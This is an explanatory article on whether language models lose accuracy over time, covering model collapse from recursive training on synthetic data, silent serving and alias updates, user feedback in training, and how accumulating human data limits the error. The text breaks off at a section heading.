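# Do AI models become less accurate over time? The evidence on model collapse, user feedback and gradual drift

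## What would it mean for a model to drift away from correctness?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers update or replace the models many times a year. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) notes that almost every widely used assistant has drawn complaints that it "got dumber".

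Some people go further and predict a lasting decline. They argue that the web is filling with model-written text and developers train new models on the web, so each model should be a little worse than the last. Rzeczpospolita's *AI staje się coraz głupsza?* ("Is AI getting stupider?", 2026), an article in a Polish national daily, reported that scientists at Oxford and Cambridge were raising the alarm over falling answer quality. In the same month, Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026), on the consumer site Tom's Guide, said that model-written text "might be poisoning the next ChatGPT", but also that new research pointed to a way of stopping it. The worry has a scientific source in Shumailov, Gal and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), which found that indiscriminate training on model output irreversibly damages the resulting models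 and named this effect model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues' *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) has since counted at least eight definitions of the term.

Gradual drift is a slow, cumulative loss of correctness across updates or model versions. A regression is a measurable worsening after one change. A product that breaks on Tuesday and works again on Thursday had a regression. Drift would look like a loss of half a point of accuracy with every new version for years, with no single update responsible for the decline.

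### What stays fixed and what can change

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them. During training, the model has to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences as the training procedure makes slight adjustments to the weights.

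After training ends, chatting with the model does not change its weights. They stay the same until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. If a user corrects a wrong date, the correction becomes part of the text that the model receives for the rest of that conversation, and the next answer may well take it into account. A new conversation starts without the correction, unless the product has a memory feature that saves notes and adds them to later inputs. So a model does not wear out with use, and it changes lastingly only if someone alters the weights or the system around them.

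A model's answers vary even when its weights haven't changed. A sentence usually has several plausible continuations, and the program selects among them partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model trains for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. In post-training, developers adapt this base model for use. They may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a score (the reward signal) goes up for outputs they want and down for outputs they don't. The score follows people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a check, such as whether a mathematical answer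 is right. Only the check ties the score directly to correctness, since people can prefer a wrong answer.

The serving layer sits between the weights and the user. It includes the hardware, routing, settings, system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and whatever decides how much of a long conversation reaches the model. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Any of those parts can change on its own. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for its API customers (outside developers who connect their own software to the model) in February 2026 without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns customers that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and that an infrastructure update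 is the most likely cause when a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly.

The same product name can refer to different models over time. A snapshot is a model version that the provider promises not to change, while an alias is a name that can point to different snapshots. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model currently in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Names don't reliably show which kind they are. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme in between. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved one name, deepseek-chat, through ten releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers they examined, two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias stood for. None of the seven that also ran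 a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot was behind it. A person who says that a chatbot has got worse since spring usually can't find out whether it is still the same model.

### Where model output and user reactions get in

A model's text can affect its successors only if they are trained on it. The European Union now requires developers to publish a description of their training data. The template for this description treats scraped web data, user data and synthetic data (material that a model produced) as separate sources, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists all three. The web data include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to May 2026. The user data come from products such as ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. The synthetic data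 come from models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't give the proportions, only a total of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

Developers know more about some of these sources than others. When OpenAI uses synthetic data, it knows that a machine wrote the text and can check it before use. The same is true of distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A web crawl collects human and machine-written pages together, mostly without labels, and the machine-written ones may come from any company's model.

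Chats contain the model's answers as well as the user's questions, corrections and thanks. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on chats from its consumer products unless users opt out, and that giving a thumbs up or thumbs down may send the entire conversation into training even if they have opted out. OpenAI excludes business and API data by default. Anthropic adopted a similar opt-out rule for its Claude.ai chatbot in September 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

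User reactions take a long time to affect the weights of most models, but the process can be very quick. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer. Cursor gives users a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of their interactions, turns their responses into reward signals and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The full cycle takes about five hours.

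### Correctness, perceived accuracy and diversity

"Worse" can refer to at least three properties of a model's answers, including how often they are correct, how varied they are and how often users judge them correct. One may change without the others. Suppose a hundred people each ask a model for a prime number between 10 and 30. Ninety get a right answer, and all six possible right answers appear among them. The other ten get 21 or 27. Each person sees only one answer, and eighty of the hundred judge theirs to be correct.

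| | Answers that are correct | Answers that users judge correct | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 80 | 8 |
| Only correctness falls | 70 | 80 | 8 |
| Only perceived accuracy falls | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| Only diversity falls | 90 | 80 | 2 |

In the second row, the model gives 21 and 27 more often, and nobody checks its answers. In the third, the answers are the same as at the start, but users trust them less because they have been reading about AI mistakes. In the last row, the model always gives 17 or 21. It serves its users just as well as before, and they don't notice that the answers have become less varied because they don't see each other's.

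Losing variety is harmless for prime numbers, but elsewhere it can make a model less correct. A doctor who describes an odd set of symptoms may need the name of a rare disease, and such rare cases make up what statisticians call the tail of the data. A model that has lost the tail will do as well as before on common illnesses but fail on this patient. The change would barely affect the score on a test made up mostly of common questions, which is one reason a claim about "accuracy" means little unless we know which questions it covers.

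### The drift claim, link by link

The claim that retraining will wear away correctness is true only if model output or user reactions enter the training data, the new model inherits the errors in them, nothing removes those errors, and the process repeats.

Machine-written text introduces errors into a model only if the text is wrong and there is enough of it to matter beside the rest of the training data. A web page that repeats a chatbot's correct answer does no harm to correctness. User feedback introduces errors only if it departs from the truth in a consistent direction. For example, users who regularly reward a pleasant falsehood over an unwelcome fact push the model's weights toward such falsehoods. Occasional wrong clicks add noise that largely averages out over many clicks.

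A model does not automatically inherit the errors of an older model whose text it trains on. If a thousand pages give the right year for a battle and three give a wrong one, a model learning to predict text will mostly learn the right year. It is more likely to inherit an error when correct sources are scarce, or when the older model gave the same wrong answer every time rather than many different ones.

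Errors also have to survive every stage that could remove them. Developers filter web data before training, and they can use a verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, to decide which generated answers to keep. Fresh human data may outweigh the mistakes, and tests before release may catch a bad version, as Cursor's are meant to. Errors that survive all of this are likely to be ones that the filters and tests were not built to find.

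Repetition would turn a one-off loss into drift. In each round, a model generates data and the next model trains on them. How far the damage goes depends on how much of it carries over. Let *e* be the share of answers that the current model gets wrong, *b* the share that the next model would get wrong without any inherited errors, and *k* the fraction of the current model's errors that the next model inherits. If the errors add up, the next model's error rate is *b* + *k* × *e*.

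Suppose *b* is 5% and the first model has inherited no errors. If *k* is one half, the error rate over successive models runs 5%, 7.5%, 8.75%, 9.4%, and levels off at 10%, which is *b* / (1 − *k*). If *k* is 1, it runs 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and keeps climbing. But developers also change their methods between rounds. If they bring *b* down to 2% while *k* stays at one half, the error rate settles at 4%, below the first model's 5%, even though half of each model's errors still pass to the next. Real errors won't add up this neatly, and *k* may change between rounds. Still, this example shows that errors can pass from model to model without correctness falling indefinitely, or even falling at all.

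An experimenter can make every link in the process hold by design, for instance by training each model only on the unfiltered output of the previous one. A decline in that setting shows that the process can happen. Showing that it has happened in a product would require evidence about that product's data, checks and versions. Showing that it is happening gradually across the field would also require evidence that correctness has fallen over several successive versions of models from more than one developer, and that the training data caused the fall.

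### Other explanations for the same complaint

A user who finds that answers have got worse may be right and still not be looking at drift.

The software that serves the model may have changed. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that some image tasks might improve. Until then, people had been getting weaker answers on those tasks for a reason unrelated to training data. If an update introduced a bug like this, it would look to users like the model had declined, and fixing the bug would reverse the change.

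The name may also now refer to a different model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the short names sonnet, opus and haiku refer to the latest version unless the customer chooses a specific one. A new version can be better overall but worse at the task a particular user cares about. It can also be worse because the developer traded some quality for, say, speed or lower cost. These are regressions, and going back to the old snapshot undoes them.

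A model can also become less accurate because the world changes. Anthropic states in *Choosing a model* that it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January of that year. Such a model's answer about who leads a country, or which version of a piece of software is current, can be right at release and later become wrong even though its weights haven't changed. This is a real loss of correctness, but retraining fixes it rather than causing it.

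The last thing that can change is the person judging the model. Chen and colleagues describe a complaint as a comparison between what someone receives and what they expected, so an unchanged answer can disappoint someone whose standards have risen. A person may also start to read more closely and notice mistakes that were always there. People also change what they ask as they learn what AI can do. Someone who began by asking for birthday poems and now asks tax questions will see more failures from the same model.

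## How can training on its own output make a model worse?

Suppose a developer trains a new model only on text that an older model wrote. The new model can't learn a fact that is missing from that text, even if the fact appeared in the original human writing, and it may learn the older model's mistakes. If the developer repeats the procedure, the third model learns only from the second model's output, which is another step removed from the human writing.

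Shumailov, Gal and colleagues trace the damage to three sources of error. The main one is that every sample is finite. A model may give a rare phrase the right small probability and still never produce it in a million sentences, so a model trained on those sentences has no example of it to learn from. An infinitely large sample would remove this error.

Models also have limited expressiveness, so they can represent only some patterns. For example, a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks. If it is fitted to the heights of equal numbers of parents and toddlers at a playgroup, the curve is highest at around 130 cm, a height that hardly anyone there has, and more data won't help. Without other errors, this mistake happens only once, because the next model learns from the first curve's output, which another bell curve can match perfectly.

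The remaining source of error is the training procedure that adjusts the model's weights. It may favour some solutions over others, so a model can end up with wrong probabilities even if it had enough data and could have represented the right ones. These errors also interact, because a more expressive model may fit the real pattern better but also reproduce more of the random noise in its sample.

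Shumailov, Gal and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the original data. This is easy to miss, as in the rare disease example. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

### Refitting a bell curve

Finite samples are enough to produce both stages, even if the model and the training are otherwise perfect. Suppose adult heights in a city follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. In each round, we draw *n* heights from the current curve, fit a new curve to them and throw the old data away.

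The maximum-likelihood method estimates the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. Heights in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out a little too small on average. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* in every round, and after *t* rounds it is

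(1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × the original variance.

With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original, which gives a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the average were still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would have fallen from one in 44 to about one in 2,100.

The average drifts away from 170 cm, though. The mean of 100 heights is usually off by about 1 cm, and the next round starts from the new position. Over 100 rounds, these random steps add up to about 8 cm (root mean square). Nothing corrects this drift, because no later round uses the heights of actual people. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the total loss of information, and that no estimation method can fundamentally beat this rate without outside help.

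Statisticians often correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance at its original value. But in any single run, the variance of the fitted curve still goes to zero with probability 1. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues proved this, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), by Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, proves it too. It happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100, half of all runs have less than about 36% of the original variance, while a few runs with unusually wide curves keep the average at its original value.

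Larger samples slow the process. Under maximum likelihood, the expected variance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its original value when *n* = 10,000, compared with 100 rounds when *n* = 100. The proofs keep the sample size fixed and let the number of rounds grow without limit, so they establish where the process ends but not how long it takes.

They also assume full replacement. The general formula in the Nature paper allows a mixture of data from the newest model, the previous round and the original source, with weights α, β and γ, but its theorems set β and γ to zero. (The first printing had α and γ at zero by mistake. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed the symbol and changed nothing else.)

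### Losing a rare fact

A similar calculation works for facts. If 1,000 statements are drawn at random from a source in which 1 in 1,000 gives a certain fact, each statement has a 0.999 chance of being about something else. The chance that the fact is missing from all of them is therefore 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give it a probability of zero, and it can't return in any later round. If it is present, it may appear once or more often, and the next round starts from that new frequency.

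| Rounds | Chance that the fact has disappeared | Average number of copies if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 53% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 6.3 |

If the source held 1,000 equally common facts, about 160 would be left after ten rounds, each repeated about six times on average. Sampling would have removed the other 840 without making the surviving facts false. The model would give wrong answers when somebody asked about one of the missing facts and it produced something plausible instead.

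In late collapse, a single fact would fill the entire text. With 1,000 statements per round, this takes about 2,000 rounds on average, so early collapse matters much more for any realistic number of rounds. Using more text per round makes it less likely that a given fact is lost, but some facts will always be rare enough to be at risk. With 10,000 statements, a fact with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would be missing only about once in 22,000 tries, but a fact with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of disappearing.

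Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, checked this kind of calculation against real language models. The simplest was a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. Le trained it on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or from *Moby-Dick*, and then for twelve rounds on only its own output. After the twelve rounds, 20% of the rare words remained in the Darwin training text and 18% in the Melville text. A calculation based on random sampling of words predicted the remaining share at every round to within three percentage points. Grammar also got worse, and by the last round the Darwin model was producing text such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept".

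The prediction failed for OPT-125m, a small neural language model that Meta had already trained on a large amount of text. After ten rounds it had kept 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% expected from sampling alone. Le restarted from Meta's original weights in every round, and those weights could supply words that had vanished from the training text. So the claim that a missing word can't return is too strong for a pretrained model. *SIGMA* (2026) also restarted from the same base model each time and measured how closely the model's outputs clustered. The outputs moved only slightly closer together, but they continued to do so through all 50 rounds.

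### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues had used the same small model, OPT-125m (125 million weights), in the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They began by training it further on wikitext2, which contains about two million words of Wikipedia articles.

They measured perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34.

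They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced wikitext2 exactly. The researchers trained the next model on the artificial dataset, used that model to write another dataset, and so on, and tested every model on real Wikipedia text. They ran each version of the experiment five times with different random seeds.

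In one version, the researchers kept no original data and trained for five passes over the text in each round. They describe the models as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This more likely means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, than that it rose from 20 to 28, because the first model scored 34. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than the model did before this training, when it scored 115. In the other version, the researchers trained for ten passes, mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every round, and found only minor degradation.

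The published samples show how the text changed in the first version of the experiment. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the round-five model listed languages into which something had been translated, and the round-nine model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. But the first model, trained only on real articles, had already dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. It wasn't a dependable source of facts, and the experiment didn't test whether later models were less accurate.

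Later models produced more passages that the first model rated as highly probable, which is the narrowing expected from the bell curve. They also produced some passages that the first model would practically never have written, so new errors were building up. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases might be causing the trouble, but when they penalised repetition in a further test, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

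It is unclear how much of the narrowing came from retraining itself. The researchers generated text with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Beam search drops unusual wording even when the model has given it the right probability. The prompts also brought human text into every round, which may have slowed the decline.

Le's version used ordinary random sampling and no human prompts, and perplexity rose from 47 to 102 in ten rounds. This suggests that prompts may have been reducing the damage, but Le also trained on much less text, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much the prompts mattered.

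These perplexity figures all show worse prediction of human text, which is only loosely related to correctness. Every word counts towards perplexity, including words that only affect style. A model can become less certain about phrasing and still rank the right answer first, or it can predict ordinary prose well and still get a date wrong.

### Images that lose variety

Researchers can measure the quality and variety of images separately. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. They also trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, on 60,000 handwritten digits. They then trained each later model from scratch on the same number of images, all generated by the model before it.

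The researchers measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A generator that produced the same flawless face every time would have high precision and very low recall.

When they sampled at random, both measures fell. The digits were illegible by the tenth round. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern, possibly a trace of the generator's architecture, that became more visible with every round. Finite sampling wouldn't produce such a pattern, so it seems to have come from one of the other two sources of error.

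The researchers then adjusted the generators to favour typical images, a common way of getting better-looking results. Precision held up, but recall fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, so someone judging the images one at a time would have seen nothing wrong, but the handwriting became less varied until the model produced little more than one version of each numeral.

This adjustment, which Alemohammad and colleagues call sampling bias, brings the experiment closer to how people use generators, because users pick out the best pictures before posting them and the settings of many image products favour quality over variety. Including the same set of real images in every round of training only delayed the decline, while including enough new ones each round prevented it. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

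Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance takes so many rounds to become negligible that its disappearance matters little in practice, whereas generated images get visibly worse within a few rounds. Shrinking variance therefore can't fully explain why the images get worse.

The researchers trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch using only the images from the previous round. For every image a model generated, they measured the distance to the most similar image in its training set. The average distance, which they call the generalisation score, is high when a model makes new pictures and low when it copies its training images.

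The first models made new pictures, but after several rounds they could only reproduce images from their training sets. The score fell almost exponentially, though more slowly in runs that started with more images, up to 32,768. With only 1,024 images, even the first model was copying.

The size of the training set stayed the same within each run, so a shortage of pictures can't explain the change. Instead, the pictures had become more alike. They gathered in many tight clusters, while the range that the clusters covered hardly changed. Variance barely changes when this happens because it measures how far the pictures are from their average. The researchers used an estimate of entropy based on how far each picture is from its nearest neighbour. Entropy fell steadily, and its correlation with the logarithm of the generalisation score was 0.91. Variance tracked the score much less well. Shi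 and colleagues don't claim to have explained why entropy falls, but they name finite data, training errors and the model's own biases as possible causes.

The face, digit and CIFAR-10 experiments mostly measure lost diversity, along with some loss of visual quality. They can't show a fall in the kind of correctness that matters for a chatbot, because there is no correct portrait of an imaginary person.

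### When the answers themselves become wrong

Researchers have only recently begun to test models trained this way on questions with known answers. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, for about fourteen rounds on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was synthetic. They tested it on 500 questions about subjects such as world religions and American history, taken from MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

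Accuracy fell in all three cases, and it fell sooner when a larger share of the training data was synthetic. At first the model still gave well-formed answers, but more of them were wrong. With fully synthetic training, it later became incoherent, and its accuracy approached that of random guessing among four options.

One of the questions was about religious politics in ancient India. After one round of fully synthetic training, the model gave the right answer with a probability of 0.82. After two rounds, it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.81, and by round eleven it was producing gibberish. But the starting model had also got this question wrong, so the averages across questions are better evidence than any single result.

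Even the averages leave some doubt about the cause, because further training on any narrow body of text, human or synthetic, can make a model lose some of what it learned before. Keisha and colleagues did no run on human text alone, which would have shown the size of this effect. In a separate test on world religions, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points per round when the training text was general, but by only 0.05 when it was about religion. The subject of the text clearly mattered a lot, although the earlier decline at higher synthetic shares suggests that its origin mattered too.

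Other experiments have found similar results. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reported that a Meta LLaMA model's scores fell over six stages of recursive training on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues studied continual pretraining, in which developers extend a model's original training with new text. When a high share of the text was synthetic, accuracy dropped consistently over the rounds, though selecting the data more carefully reduced the effect somewhat.

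Le's experiment with invented facts shows most clearly how the errors arise, because the model couldn't have known the answers beforehand. Le made up 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities and wrote sentences that mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. Le then trained OPT-125m on such sentences for ten rounds, restarting from Meta's weights each time. The model named the right city for about 55% of the people when all the training text was newly written from the original facts, but for 19% when 70% of the text came from the previous model.

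That large difference depended on the restart. When each model instead continued from the previous model's weights, accuracy with the same mixture reached 65%, higher than restarted models reached with entirely new text. The weights carried facts from one round to the next, and each round added more. An experiment that restarts the model every round can therefore overstate how many facts a developer would lose by training the same model further.

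Continuing from old weights was a disadvantage when the facts changed. In another test, 40% of the people moved to a new city between rounds. The models that continued from old weights gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for those that restarted and at most 3% for those trained entirely on new text. A model can copy a statement perfectly and still be wrong, because the statement was true when an earlier model learned it but no longer is. The three sources of error don't cover this case, since they all concern errors in copying a fixed body of knowledge.

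### How close the early experiments come to current practice

The experiments behind the original warnings date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that were small even then. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. Their training text had about two million words, while OpenAI's total for GPT-6 Astra is more than 10 trillion tokens.

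Larger samples are less likely to lose a fact by chance. A fact that occurs once in a million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of two million, but a sample of a billion would contain about a thousand copies. At the scale of current models, chance alone will hardly ever remove such a fact, though it could still remove one that appears on only a handful of web pages. Larger samples also don't reduce the other two sources of error or correct a generator that produces typical output too often.

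Fully replacing the data is less realistic than using small models. Alemohammad and colleagues call it a worst case that mostly reflects niche examples. A developer with a good collection of human text has no obvious reason to delete it before training each new model. The early experiments also used generated material without checking whether it was correct, but developers can check it.

The number of rounds is another difference. A company that trained a new base model once a year would need ten years to match Le's ten rounds. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found in large-scale tests that a single round of training on synthetic data didn't necessarily make a model worse at predicting held-out text, although synthetic text written in the style of textbooks did produce patterns resembling collapse.

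Of the early findings, the loss of variety under sampling bias probably applies best to current practice, because it doesn't require a small model and people still prefer to publish the output that looks best. The steep declines in prediction and accuracy are much less certain to apply, because most of them come from runs with little or no human text left.

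## Does the damage still occur when human data stay in the training set?

Most of the steep declines in the early experiments came from replacing all the training data, including the human text, after each round. A developer can instead accumulate data by adding each round's output to everything from earlier rounds. All the human data then stay in the training set, but their share shrinks. If every round adds the same amount, they make up half of the set in round two, a tenth in round ten and 1% in round one hundred.

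Two papers seem to disagree about whether keeping human data in the training set helps. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that accumulating data avoids model collapse, but *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that as little as 1% synthetic data can still cause it. Both proofs use linear regression, which is simple enough to show exactly where the results differ.

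### Why keeping the old data limits the error

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. Suppose someone records the rents of 111 flats and ten features of each, such as floor area and distance from the centre, and fits a weight for each feature. The weights come out slightly wrong because rents also vary for reasons that the features don't capture. The fitted model then produces an invented rent for each of the same 111 flats by adding random noise to its prediction.

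Let *w*\* be the true weights and *e*₁ the first model's error, so that *w*₁ = *w*\* + *e*₁. A second model that trains only on the invented rents has *w*₁ as its target instead of *w*\*, and it adds an error of its own. Under replacement, the model in round *n* therefore has the weights

*w*ₙ = *w*\* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ.

The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up. If the first model's expected squared error is *V*, the model in round *n* has an expected squared error of *n* × *V*.

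Under accumulation, the model in round *n* trains on *n* batches of rents at once. The flats are the same in every batch, so its weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give separately. The first *n* − 1 batches average to *w*ₙ₋₁, and the newest one gives *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ. The result is

*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ/*n*.

Each new error now counts only 1/*n* as much, so it adds *V*/*n*² to the expected squared error. The total is *V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), and the sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms we add.

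Gerstgrasser and colleagues give the first round's error as *V* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* the number of features and *T* the number of flats. With σ² = 1, *d* = 10 and *T* = 111, *V* is 0.1.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace, but with more data each round | Accumulate | The same amount of data as accumulate, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
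| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |
| No limit | grows forever | grows forever | 0.1645 | 0 |

In the middle case, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but on as much of it as the accumulated set would contain. This tests whether accumulation works only because the training set gets bigger. The error becomes *V* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows slowly but has no upper limit. So the extra volume explains much of the improvement over ten rounds, but the old data keep the error bounded. Volume alone could also keep it bounded if it grew faster than the number of rounds. With *n*² times as much data in round *n*, the sum would again be 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses a growth condition of this kind in a more general proof.

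The π²/6 limit depends on the errors having no consistent direction. Language models often err in one direction, for instance when their settings favour typical wording. Suppose every invented rent is also too low by the same amount *b*. By the same algebra, each round then adds *b*/*n* to the bias. The total bias is about 1.9*b* after ten rounds and 4.2*b* after a hundred, compared with 9*b* and 99*b* under replacement. Accumulating data still slows the drift a great deal, but the drift no longer has a limit.

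Other proofs go beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) covers maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining. Under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the share of real data goes to zero, and the sample size needs to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases that break those assumptions, where collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the old data are kept. These cases are artificial, but it's unclear whether large language models meet the assumptions.

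### Tests on language models, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. In each round, the newest model wrote a set of stories as large as the original collection, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch, either on that new set alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far.

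The researchers measured test loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on stories from the original collection. Under replacement, the loss rose for every model they tried, and by round eight the largest model's output included "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. A low sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, sped up the damage under replacement, but the loss still didn't rise under accumulation. That's encouraging because the proof leaves out consistent biases like this one towards probable words, although slow growth of the sort calculated above would be hard to see in so few rounds.

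However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories dataset, so the experiment shows what happens when developers keep the first dataset, rather than human data specifically.

The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. In a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, the loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. In a model that generates celebrity faces, the loss still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. Its later pictures still varied in major ways, such as between men and women, but details like glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier image study in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. That study had a different design and a much smaller dataset, and they leave the discrepancy unexplained.

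Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that earlier papers had used to demonstrate collapse. One was the repeated fitting of a bell curve. When data accumulate, the expected variance no longer goes to zero but settles at

original variance × sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*),

where *n* is the number of samples per round. For the example of adult heights with *n* = 100, this is 98.4% of the original variance, and the average ends up about 1.3 cm from the true 170 cm. A hundred rounds of replacement left 37% of the variance and moved the average by about 8 cm.

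Another setting was kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up to get a smooth curve. Replacing the earlier data with generated data soon made the curve a poor match for real data. Adding generated data to the earlier data kept the match fairly stable, and sometimes made it better than with real data alone, because the generated points filled gaps between the real ones. In the simplest version of the method, the error can still grow forever when data accumulate, but very slowly.

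For the remaining setting, the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer2, a set of prompts and replies. The largest model has 27 billion weights, more than 200 times as many as the model in the Nature experiment. The loss rose when generated data replaced the earlier data, but not when they were added to it. This is the best evidence that the difference also appears in models of a useful size, though only for fine-tuning. Nobody has run ten rounds of full pretraining at that scale.

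### When the training budget stays the same

When data accumulate, training each new model takes more compute, because it trains on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a workflow in which all data stay in the pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

A model sees less human text when it is trained on a fixed-size sample of the pool instead of the whole pool. If the pool starts with 12,500 human examples and each round adds 12,500 generated ones, a model trained on the whole pool always sees all the human examples, while a model trained on a sample of 12,500 sees about 1,250 of them in round ten and about 125 in round one hundred.

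The researchers tried this in the three settings above, as well as in linear regression and in pretraining on TinyStories. In all five settings, the loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement. They describe the deterioration as "slow and gradual", and in most cases it levelled off. When *Position* reviewed the field in early 2025, nobody had proved that the deterioration must level off.

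The slow loss under a fixed budget is the result that looks most like gradual drift. Whether it matters for commercial models depends on whether their training budgets keep up with the growing pool of data. Until recently they did. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, according to *Position*. Developers also filter web data for quality rather than sampling it at random, and Kazdan and colleagues call their own experiments pessimistic because they left out such filters.

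### Why a small synthetic share can stop progress

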